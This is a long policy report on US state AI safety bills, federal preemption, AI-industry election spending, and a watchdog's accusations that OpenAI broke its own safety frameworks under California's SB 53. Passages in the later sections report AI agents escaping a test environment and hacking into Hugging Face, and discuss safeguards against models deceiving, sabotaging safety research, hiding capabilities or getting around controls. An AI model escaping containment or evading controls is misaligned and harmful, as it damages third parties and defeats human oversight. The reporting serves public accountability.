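NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, criticised the Tennessee bill in its testimony, warning that its mandates were vague and costly, raised free-speech concerns and would fall hardest on startups. The startup argument is weak for the frontier rules, which applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but better for the chatbot rules. In earlier testimony, NetChoice argued that the exception for children didn't cover public safety plans or disclosures about catastrophic risk. It was probably right, because a plan to stop a model from helping someone build a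 biological weapon isn't a child-safety measure, even if the same bill also contains child-safety measures.

Republicans could cite states' rights as a conservative reason to defy a Republican president. Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, said regulation "should be left to the states". Fifty Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump that state-led efforts were "fully consistent with conservative principles", according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). Even the Washington Examiner, which had criticised the groups' ties to the left, ran an opinion piece defending HB 286. *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026) stressed that the bill created no new agency and didn't dictate how companies designed their models.

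Encode says it deliberately seeks such "strange bedfellows". It also backs a federal AI bill from Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, as her *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* shows.

### How the White House stopped the bills

The administration wants one national standard for AI, arguing that differing state rules would hold back American companies competing with China. It opposed state legislation most bluntly in Utah, where a House committee had voted 8–0 on 27 January to approve HB 286. The White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), a one-sentence memo dated 12 February, called the bill "unfixable" without giving reasons. A source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 15 February said officials had urged Fiefia for about two weeks to drop the bill and had proposed no changes that would make it acceptable. Michael McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor,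 said the White House had raised national security concerns, but he didn't explain them.

Utah Public Radio (2026) reported that the House's Republican majority leader, Casey Snider, had the bill set aside days after the memo. The legislative history in PRIA's *Utah H.B. 286* (2026) dates that step to 5 February, a week before the memo. If the official date is right, the memo can't have caused the delay, although the private talks might have. The House never held a final vote, and the bill died when the session ended on 6 March.

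Federal officials got the bills in Nebraska and Tennessee narrowed. They pressed lawmakers in both states for changes, and some people familiar with the talks considered the pressure inappropriate, according to Axios' *Scoop* (9 April 2026). The White House said it was eager to work with partners on a national framework, and a source described the bills as just one part of broader conversations with the states.

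Yager told a committee on 7 April that the White House had suggested his amendment, after a phone call that morning. He said the bill no longer regulated a company just for being a frontier developer and now covered "only chatbots." The Tennessee House passed its version on 16 April with no votes against. But the Senate had sent Yager's bill back to committee the day before, and it was still there when the session ended a week later.

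In Nebraska, the committee replaced the entire text of Storer's bill with another senator's chatbot bill. The committee didn't explain why in its statement, so the White House's role there is less certain than in Tennessee. The new text was not lenient on industry, since it would have let parents sue chatbot companies. It never reached a final vote, and the single-chamber legislature shelved it on 17 April, according to LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026).

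Nebraska did pass a different chatbot law that month, as part of a bill on agricultural data that received 49 votes in favour. The law requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI and adds protections for minors, according to Ungovr's *Nebraska* (2026). It began as a separate bill from Senator Eliot Bostar. Tech Nebraska, a technology industry association, had supported that bill.

Combining child protection with catastrophic risk won the groups allies, but it also made the bills easy to split. Officials could remove the rules on frontier developers and keep the part that voters cared about most. A bill limited to child protection could also fail. Utah's separate chatbot bill, HB 438, passed the House 68–1 but fell three votes short in the Senate, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*.

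### Other Republican-led states

The pressure extended beyond the bills that Encode and Secure AI Project supported. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* describes how Missouri legislators backed away from a broad AI liability bill amid warnings that the state could lose $900 million in federal broadband money. AI bills also stalled in Louisiana. In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis backed parental controls for minors using AI and limits on copying people's likenesses. The state Senate passed his bill overwhelmingly, but it failed in the House, whose speaker preferred to wait for federal rules. DeSantis then put AI on the agenda for a special session.

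Florida's example shows that Republican legislators had doubts of their own about state regulation. Without White House pressure, at least one of the three safety-plan bills might well have passed, most likely Tennessee's. But unanimous committee votes in January and March were weak evidence that a bill would survive serious opposition.

Utah is the most likely place for another attempt. Fiefia campaigned against the influence of AI super PACs and beat a sitting senator, Dan McCay, by 69.5% to 30.5% in June's Republican primary. His stand on AI did not stop him from winning, though many issues affect a primary. Now a senator-elect, he told Axios that he would keep working on AI policy (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* (Banta, 2026) reported in September that Utah lawmakers expected to set new AI rules. That month Governor Cox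 called for whistleblower protections and mandatory safety reports, both of which were in HB 286. A federal law overriding state AI laws could still block a new version of the bill before Utah passes it.

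## Federal preemption and election spending

One act of Congress could undo most of what Encode and its allies have won in the states. It could override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois and stop Utah from passing one. Groups that sponsor state bills therefore also have to defend them in Washington. Companies and investors who want one national rule oppose them, and some have put tens of millions of dollars into congressional elections.

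### Two failed attempts and an executive order

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tried to use the 2025 budget bill to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. When the plan met resistance, its supporters offered to shorten the moratorium to five years and limit it to states seeking federal broadband grants (Lima-Strong, 2025, *It’s Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium*). On 1 July 2025, the Senate still voted 99–1 for an amendment from Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that removed it from the bill.

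The vote made preemption look less popular than it was. By November, Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, was considering adding a moratorium to the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress almost always passes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans needed some Democratic votes. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, promised to block the moratorium, and Congress passed the defence act in December without it.

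On 11 December 2025, while the defence act was awaiting final passage, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Only Congress can preempt those laws, as Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard* (2026) points out, so the order relied on lawsuits and the threat of withheld funding. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws within 90 days. States with such laws would lose access to part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes objections from governors and lawmakers in both parties, many of whom doubted that the order was legal.

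Officials were slow to carry it out. The task force existed by January 2026, but National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* noted in May that the Commerce Department's review of state laws had stalled. On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on a statement that federal regulation implicitly overrides conflicting parts of laws like Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

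Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the state's AI act in May, after the Justice Department and xAI had sued over the original but before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the change, but the administration evidently doesn't need to win in court to see a state law weakened.

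### The proposals of 2026

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a centre-right think tank, told Roll Call that the main objection to the moratorium had been that "you can't preempt something with nothing." Proposals in 2026 increasingly offered something in exchange for preemption.

The White House's four-page framework of 20 March asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The same month, PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* described a plan by House Republican leaders to attach preemption to a package of children's online safety bills. The package might have answered one of the main objections to the 2025 moratorium, but Congress still didn't pass preemption.

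The Great American AI Act, the June draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, was a more serious offer. Large developers would have to hire licensed auditors every six months and could face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). On both points the draft was stricter than any of the three state laws. In exchange, it would impose the three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. The audit and transparency rules would expire with the freeze unless Congress renewed them.

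Labour unions, consumer advocates and a House Democratic commission on AI rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states sent a letter opposing the freeze, which they warned technology companies would use in court to attack other state laws. Broadband Breakfast reported this in its profile of Doug Fiefia, one of the signatories.

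Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into 11 bills. Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that this avoided sending one large bill to as many as eight committees. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced on 23 July. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These areas are the core of the laws that Encode campaigned for.

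Anthropic circulated a draft bill in the autumn. According to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the federal government block a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, but only with a judge's approval, and would override some state laws, including some of California's. In June, the company had written that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". Critics thought the draft was too weak to meet that condition. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The blogger Zvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that the draft combined stronger preemption with weaker enforcement.

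Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal policy work, answered that preemption should be narrow and that the draft left states free to protect children and whistleblowers. He promised to revise the wording so that states could also set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He also gave a political reason for the clause, writing that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't limit regulation somewhere. Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes the reply at length.

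The timing made critics more suspicious. After the White House met with AI executives in September, Zvi warned of signs that Republicans would try for another moratorium in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress. Obernolte hoped for a floor vote in December on a combined version of his bills. But on 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that lawmakers still hadn't agreed whether federal rules should preempt state ones.

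The election has made a simple ban much less likely. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to use "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it were more protective than the federal one. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would presumably survive if the federal deadline were 15 days, as in the June draft. The comparison is harder if one law has a shorter deadline and the other covers more incidents. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan hasn't released the full text.

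Democrats will still be four votes short of 60 in the Senate, and Trump can veto what they pass. A federal safety law would therefore need Republican support, and some Republicans will probably ask for stronger preemption in return. Encode and its allies may soon have to decide how good a federal law would have to be for them to give up a state one.

### The coalition against preemption

Encode says it built a coalition against preemption and still runs it. The range of allies Revanur describes, from bereaved mothers to singers, suited the politics of July 2025. Lima-Strong reported that many of the moratorium's opponents were concerned about overriding state rules on child safety and copyright, which mothers and singers could speak about from experience. A coalition that talked only about catastrophic risk would probably have reached fewer Republicans.

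Republican governors and numerous consumer groups also spoke out against the moratorium, and Blackburn offered the amendment that removed it. After the executive order, Governor DeSantis insisted that Florida would keep regulating AI, and Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue. EPIC supplied legal arguments at each stage, but state officials already knew that they would lose power.

Ninety-nine senators voted to remove the moratorium, so the Senate would very likely have removed it even without Encode. The coalition may have mattered more in less public fights, such as the one over the defence act, where a few doubtful Republicans could help keep preemption out before any public vote. But the public record doesn't show which groups changed anyone's mind in that fight.

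### One national rule or many state ones

Supporters of preemption argue that AI companies operate nationwide and shouldn't need a different product or procedure in each state. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), gave the example of online safety laws, some of which require companies to check users' ages while others restrict the collection or storage of the personal data they would use to do it. He also warned that small businesses would be least able to afford to comply with conflicting rules and might withdraw from some states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

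CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that nearly all of this, about $561 billion, is extra tax revenue that CCIA's economist expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate therefore depends on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises productivity.

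Another argument for preemption is competition with China. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said a patchwork of rules could disrupt American innovation at a critical time, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026).

The patchwork argument is much stronger for AI law in general than for frontier safety. Only three states have frontier safety laws, and those laws are nearly alike and apply mostly to very large companies. Small businesses worried about conflicting rules on hiring software or age checks would gain nothing from repealing SB 53.

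*The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025), by EPIC's director, argues that states have led on technology policy for years because Congress hasn't acted, and that they can test ideas on a small scale. Butler accepts that Congress could set a common standard, but wants it to match the strongest state protections. Fiefia told the December debate that "Three years is a lifetime in AI", so even a temporary freeze would be too long.

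Fiefia also conceded that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, though he thought states should keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Yet he plans to reintroduce his Utah bill on safety plans next year. The two positions are compatible if state frontier laws are a stopgap until Congress acts. On that view, the dispute is mainly over what Congress must pass before states give up their authority, and floor preemption is attractive because states could accept a federal rule without losing a stronger one of their own.

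### The money on each side

Leading the Future, the main super PAC supporting preemption, started in August 2025 and copied the methods of Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. It spends through Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, runs adverts about AI policy and doesn't have to disclose its donors.

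The network says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) names the largest known donors as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who gave $25 million together, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $12.5 million each in 2025. The main committee's filing showed only $50.3 million raised directly. Some of the difference may have gone to other parts of the network, and outsiders can't trace any money that went to Build American AI.

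On the other side, the Public First network supports candidates who want stricter AI rules. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead it. By September 2026 its main fundraising group, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. A much smaller super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, started in June to oppose candidates the AI industry supports.

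The table compares these sums with the best available figures for the three nonprofits. The two sets of figures measure different things, so only their rough scale is comparable.

| Organisation | Amount | What it measures | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project | About $50,000 | Money in the bank | Late 2024 |
| LASST | About $756,000 | Annual revenue | 2024 |
| Encode | $516,000 | Largest grant on public record | 2025 |
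| Guardrails Alliance | More than $1.3 million | Spending on two House races | November 2026 |
| Public First | $80 million | Money raised | September 2026 |
| Public First | More than $63 million | Midterm spending | November 2026 |
| Leading the Future | $125 million | Money raised | Second half of 2025 |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | Midterm spending | November 2026 |

Leading the Future spent about $8 million against one candidate, Alex Bores. That is four times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund has recommended for Encode, LASST and Midas combined since 2024.

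The nonprofits have a well-funded ally in Public First, which spent more on the midterms than Leading the Future did. Much of that money came from Anthropic, a frontier developer. Encode and Midas would not accept Anthropic's money themselves, but its spending helps their cause. Anthropic also has its own view of which state laws should survive federal preemption.

### Races where AI money mattered

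Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, lost a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan in June. Public First spent $15 million to help him, nearly twice what Leading the Future spent to stop him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Because the group that spent more backed the losing candidate, the race isn't evidence that the side with more money wins. The result may still frighten other legislators, who will remember that he sponsored an AI law and then lost.

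The victory also hurt Leading the Future's fundraising. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said in October that he wouldn't give again.

In November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates whom Leading the Future had backed won, with two races still uncalled, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Leading the Future's record looks better mostly because it gave to many candidates in safe seats. Both networks spent mainly on primaries, so neither can take much credit for the Democratic landslide. The Intercept found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

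Leading the Future and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). She lost to a Democrat in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that two other Republicans the AI industry backed, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, also lost.

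Scott Wiener's election was probably Public First's most useful win for the state laws. Wiener, who wrote SB 53, will enter the House in January, after Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting him. Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's original AI law, also won with its help. Earlier in the year, it spent more than $1.6 million supporting Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI and narrowly won her primary. Several Republicans it supported lost, which is a problem for a group that wants laws to pass with votes from both parties.

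Winning candidates don't always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the super PAC's largest beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails. But Leading the Future doesn't need a Senate majority to stop a federal bill. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes to pass the Senate.

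### Midas investigates Build American AI

As a charity, Midas couldn't campaign in these races, but it could investigate their funders. Its best-documented case began in April 2026 with an email to Nathan Calvin of Encode. The sender, "Michael Chen", wanted a comment on a Tennessee AI bill for a news site called The Wire by Acutus. He offered only a written interview, and Calvin forwarded the email to Tyler Johnston at Midas.

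For *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston (2026) ran the site's 94 articles through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. Pangram classed 69% as entirely AI-generated, 28% as partly AI-generated and only three articles as human. Such programs can make mistakes, but the site's public code was stronger evidence of AI use. It contained a button for generating a story draft and a field for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask. Internal records showed that the whole editing process typically took under a minute per article. The site published 42 articles that its automatic reviewer had marked as needing revision.

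Johnston had much weaker evidence of who was paying. Patrick Hynes, a Republican public relations executive, had shared the site's work, and its articles often favoured his firm's clients. One client was Targeted Victory, a consulting firm whose chief executive had co-founded Leading the Future. This was a chain of business relationships, with no record of a payment.

Leading the Future replied that it hadn't known about the site until Johnston's article, that a vendor appeared to have used the site "without our knowledge", and that it had ended the vendor's work. The newsletter Obsolete, which quotes the reply, identifies Build American AI as the part of the network that had paid the vendor. The reply confirms that Johnston was right about a connection, but it doesn't show that anyone at Leading the Future ordered the articles or knew that software was writing them.

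The journalist Taylor Lorenz, not Midas, reported the second case, which concerned payments to influencers. She wrote in WIRED that marketing agencies were offering deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread Build American AI's message that China's progress in AI was a threat. Her evidence was unusually direct because one of the agencies had tried to recruit her. The Tech Oversight Project's *ICYMI* (2026) reproduces her account of two influencers who labelled their posts as adverts but didn't name the advertiser. Neither influencer replied to WIRED.

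Lorenz and Johnston then collaborated on a third story, which connected Build American AI to two X accounts that appeared to be on opposite sides. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who worry about AI, while "John Doomer" posed as one of them and used violent language. One of John Doomer's posts showed an assault rifle, two weeks before an attack on OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* presents the posts as calls for violence that Leading the Future funded. A financial connection alone wouldn't prove such a serious charge. It would also matter who wrote the posts and whether anyone at Build American AI had approved them. The Acutus case shows that a contractor may do things its client says it didn't know about.

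Johnston and other critics often call Leading the Future "OpenAI's super PAC", but OpenAI told WIRED that it had no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future or Build American AI and had given them no funding or other support. In June it added that the Brockmans had donated in a personal capacity and that the company didn't direct the super PAC's activities.

Obsolete collects evidence that OpenAI and Leading the Future are not so cleanly separated. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, helped set up Leading the Future, though he says he plays no part in its daily decisions. Build American AI's director, Nathan Leamer, referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a Transformer reporter, which OpenAI again denied. Dave Kasten, a policy strategist in Washington, said congressional offices routinely describe Leading the Future's goals as OpenAI's. The public record supports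 calling Leading the Future a super PAC that OpenAI's president funds and its chief lobbyist helped create, but not one that OpenAI itself funds.

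## Checking companies against their own safety commitments

Besides investigating political groups, The Midas Project checks whether AI companies keep their safety promises, mostly by reading documents the companies publish. Some of these promises have had legal force in California since SB 53 took effect, and in 2026 Midas twice publicly accused OpenAI of breaking the law.

### How Midas works

The Midas Project describes its work as a combination of research, outreach and public advocacy. A typical case has five steps:

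1. Midas collects what a company has promised in its safety framework, system cards and public pledges.
2. It watches for changes, because a company can rewrite a policy on its website without telling anyone. It runs a project called the Watchtower for this.
3. When the company releases a model or has an accident, Midas compares the promises with what the company did.
4. It publishes any gap in a scorecard, memo or incident analysis for regulators, investors and the public.
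5. It asks the company to correct the problem, and tries to get employees, customers and allied groups to press for the same thing.

The comparison is the hardest part. If a system card doesn't mention a test, the company may have skipped it, or run it but left it out of the card. Midas can't demand internal records, so it often can't tell which. It can still make the company answer in public, especially if a reporter asks. Much of what is known about how OpenAI interprets its own safety rules comes from its replies to Fortune about Midas's accusations.

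Midas also studies technical literature and regulatory guidance to decide what companies should promise, such as risk assessments and audits. It could therefore criticise a company for promising too little even if the company has kept every promise it made. A scorecard can easily mix this kind of criticism, which is a matter of opinion, with findings that a company broke a promise, which are mainly factual.

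### Lessons from animal welfare

Johnston took the cage-free egg campaigns as his model. Shoppers already disliked the idea of hens in small cages, so campaigners only had to connect that dislike to a particular company. In Johnston's account, animal groups began with easy targets, getting local restaurants to stop serving foie gras, and worked up to McDonald's, which agreed to phase out eggs from caged hens nationwide. He cited a tracking site, Chicken Watch, that listed 586 commitments from food manufacturers and 60 from distributors.

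The Midas Project expected Cognition to be a relatively small and easy target. The company dated from late 2023 and was already worth $2 billion, but Johnston thought it was well behind other companies on safety and wouldn't be able to ignore a campaign. The group first emailed Cognition to ask about its safety policies. When it got no reply, it started a petition, asked supporters to post about the company on social media, and gave volunteers a list of people to email and call. Johnston said the group planned to continue until it won.

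Midas demanded a policy based on risk evaluations, in which Cognition would say how it tested its coding agent for dangerous abilities and what it would do about them. Cognition instead released an acceptable use policy, which makes customers responsible for avoiding prohibited uses and says little about what the product can do. The campaign failed to get its main demand. Cognition might also have needed an acceptable use policy for ordinary commercial reasons, so even this smaller result may not have been Midas's doing.

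Johnston thought public pressure against nuclear power and genetically modified crops had gone much further than was good for society. He didn't think AI campaigners were making the same mistake, because he considered AI uniquely dangerous. Opponents of nuclear power presumably felt the same way about reactors, so his argument won't persuade anyone who doubts that AI is that dangerous.

Midas's main demand is transparency, but one early reader pointed out that its own website didn't say who worked there or who funded it. The reader said the group might be a competitor of the company it was attacking. Johnston replied that he had signed the post as founder, that the group's annual filings would be public, and that he wanted to protect contributors from powerful enemies. Another commenter responded that new organisations usually list their staff and that openness about funding would help Midas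 with policymakers.

### The Seoul Tracker and The OpenAI Files

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen technology companies pledged to adopt policies with "red lines", meaning levels of risk they would not accept in their most advanced models. Midas built the Seoul Tracker to check whether they did. It scores progress on five components of the pledge. When the deadline arrived, Midas concluded that some of the companies had missed it.

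The tracker resembles the egg campaigns more closely than Midas's other projects do. It applies the same standard to every company, so a company that falls behind can't easily say that Midas singled it out. Readers can also see that the demand is achievable because other companies have met it. But the tracker measures whether a company has a policy, so a company with an excellent policy that nobody follows could score well.

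*The OpenAI Files*, released in June 2025, collects news reports and insiders' accounts about OpenAI's governance, the integrity of its leaders and its internal culture. It argues that the company has drifted from its original mission. Midas calls it the most comprehensive collection of such concerns to date.

A dossier saves reporters and officials time, and some patterns only become visible when the incidents are in one place. But it can't be more reliable than the accounts it collects. Former employees may know things nobody else does, but they may also have left on bad terms. Several articles can rest on the same few insiders, so the number of entries may overstate the amount of independent evidence. A collection of concerns will also leave out the occasions when the company behaved well. *The OpenAI Files* is therefore more useful as a guide to the original reporting than as a judgment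 of the company.

### What SB 53 changed

The Seoul pledge was voluntary, so Midas could embarrass a company that ignored it, but nobody could fine the company. SB 53 lets the state fine large developers for breaking their own safety frameworks, though Johnston told Forlini it's "totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

This makes Midas's comparisons more valuable, because a gap between a framework and a system card may now be evidence of a violation. Only some promises count, though. A blog post or a pledge at a summit is not a safety framework, and breaking it wouldn't in itself violate this part of the law. (The law's separate ban on materially false statements might still apply.)

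The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because precise commitments are easier to break and easier for watchdogs to check than vague ones. If enforcement becomes common, companies may write shorter, vaguer frameworks.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, the company's system for classifying risks before release. A model in that category might help someone do serious damage through hacking, particularly if it ran automatically or at scale.

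Midas thought this rating triggered a further requirement. The framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cyber risk, meant to stop the model itself from misbehaving, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Midas said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

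OpenAI's system card does describe other protections, such as letting users choose which websites the coding agent may visit for each project. OpenAI says this reduces risks including leaked passwords and malicious instructions hidden on web pages. The setting limits what can go wrong when the agent is online, but it doesn't test whether the model is deceptive.

OpenAI argued that the special safeguards weren't required. It said in the system card that they apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. According to OpenAI, the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in its tests, and its own experts agreed. The company admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the statement in the system card was meant to clarify it.

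The disagreement is partly about what OpenAI's framework means. If a high cyber rating is enough to trigger the safeguards, OpenAI broke its framework unless it had safeguards it didn't mention. If the model must also be autonomous to trigger them, OpenAI may have complied. Nathan Calvin of Encode read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me." He thought OpenAI should have either followed its plan or updated it before the release.

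OpenAI's admission that its framework is ambiguous could count against it, because the company wrote the framework and could have clarified it at any time, as SB 53 allows. Instead, it announced its interpretation in the system card released with the model. But a judge might hesitate to fine a company for choosing a reasonable reading of an unclear rule. The law's good-faith exception would help OpenAI only partly, since it covers false statements and not a failure to follow the framework.

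The other disagreement is about how autonomously the model can work. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on proxies, which are easier tests that it hopes measure something similar. Midas pointed out that an older and weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This makes OpenAI's conclusion look doubtful but doesn't disprove it, because a model can lead those benchmarks and still fall below whatever threshold OpenAI used. OpenAI's own staff decided that this model did. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, and an auditor could at least look at the test results.

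On the public evidence, Midas's case was reasonable but not conclusive. Its best argument was that OpenAI should have settled the meaning of its rules before it needed to rely on them. Johnston called the possible violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". Fortune later changed its headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the accusation, and moved the company's denial higher in the article.

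### The July models

The next dispute concerned models that OpenAI hadn't released. In July 2026, agents running on its experimental models escaped a test environment and hacked into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model looked "awfully like" it met the criteria for "critical" cyber capability, the top level in the Preparedness Framework. Johnston also thought that, on "a plain reading" of the framework, it did. Calvin said the framework requires safeguards at that level before development can continue.

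If the two men were right, OpenAI should have had stricter safeguards while it was still building the model, not only before selling it. OpenAI later rated GPT-6 Astra as critical, which shows that the company was willing to use the category. That rating doesn't show that the July models were also critical, or when OpenAI should have realised it.

### GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and the missing risk tiers

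Midas's September accusation relied on a newer document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet the requirements of SB 53. The framework says OpenAI will assess each new model in four categories: "Cyber offense", "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), "Harmful manipulation" and "Loss of control". The model gets a risk tier from one to three in each category, and the higher tiers come with different safeguards.

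OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in early September. According to Forlini, none of the three system cards mentions the tiers or has sections that correspond to the four categories. Midas counted this as at least three violations.

OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under its Preparedness Framework before releasing them, and that assessment gave Astra its critical rating for cyber risk. The company told Fortune that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, and that the newer *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how its practices fit particular regulations. OpenAI's announcement of the newer framework similarly describes it as a public document "focused on specific regulatory obligations".

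That defence is strongest for cyber risk, where readers can see a rating and roughly understand it, even if it comes from the wrong scale. It is weakest for loss of control because, as Midas noted, the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess that risk, so readers have no rating to use.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also clearly covers loss of control, but it doesn't name harmful manipulation as a separate category. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists manipulation with the other three, which suggests that OpenAI also had European rules in mind when it wrote the document. A missing tier for manipulation may therefore matter less under California law, unless a court decides that a company must follow everything in its framework, including the parts the law didn't require.

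In the Astra system card, OpenAI reports that the model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, to take destructive or unauthorised actions, such as getting around controls or deleting data. Those results are relevant to loss of control, but they compare one model with another and don't measure how dangerous either is. Without a tier, outsiders can't tell which safeguards OpenAI had committed to using.

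OpenAI could have assigned the tiers internally without publishing them. It might then have followed the part of its framework about assessing models, and the dispute would be about disclosure. But SB 53 separately requires published summaries of risk assessments, so withholding the tiers might itself be a violation. OpenAI has not said in its reported statements whether it assigned any tiers. Adding them to the Astra card could have ended much of the argument, but OpenAI did not do so in its updates on 22 and 29 September.

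This accusation is stronger than the one in February because anyone can check it by searching a system card for a risk tier. Midas didn't need to guess what a model could do or choose between two readings of a sentence. OpenAI may have a good legal argument that it hasn't made in public. But the argument it did make is a better explanation for having two frameworks than for not publishing results under the one written for the law.

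Having two frameworks also makes it less clear which promises bind OpenAI. If only the Frontier Governance Framework counts under California's SB 53, OpenAI could change or ignore parts of the Preparedness Framework without breaking the law's rule on safety frameworks. In February, OpenAI defended itself by explaining what the Preparedness Framework meant. It could now argue that that framework was never the legally binding one.

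### Who can enforce SB 53

Midas can't take OpenAI to court under SB 53, because only California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can seek the law's penalties. After the February accusation, his office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but wouldn't confirm or deny any investigation.

No court has yet decided how to count violations, each of which carries a fine of up to $1 million. OpenAI could be fined at most $3 million if each of the three releases in Midas's September analysis is one violation, or $12 million if each of the twelve missing tiers counts separately. Either sum would be small for a company of OpenAI's size, so a public finding that it had broken the law would probably hurt it more than the fine.

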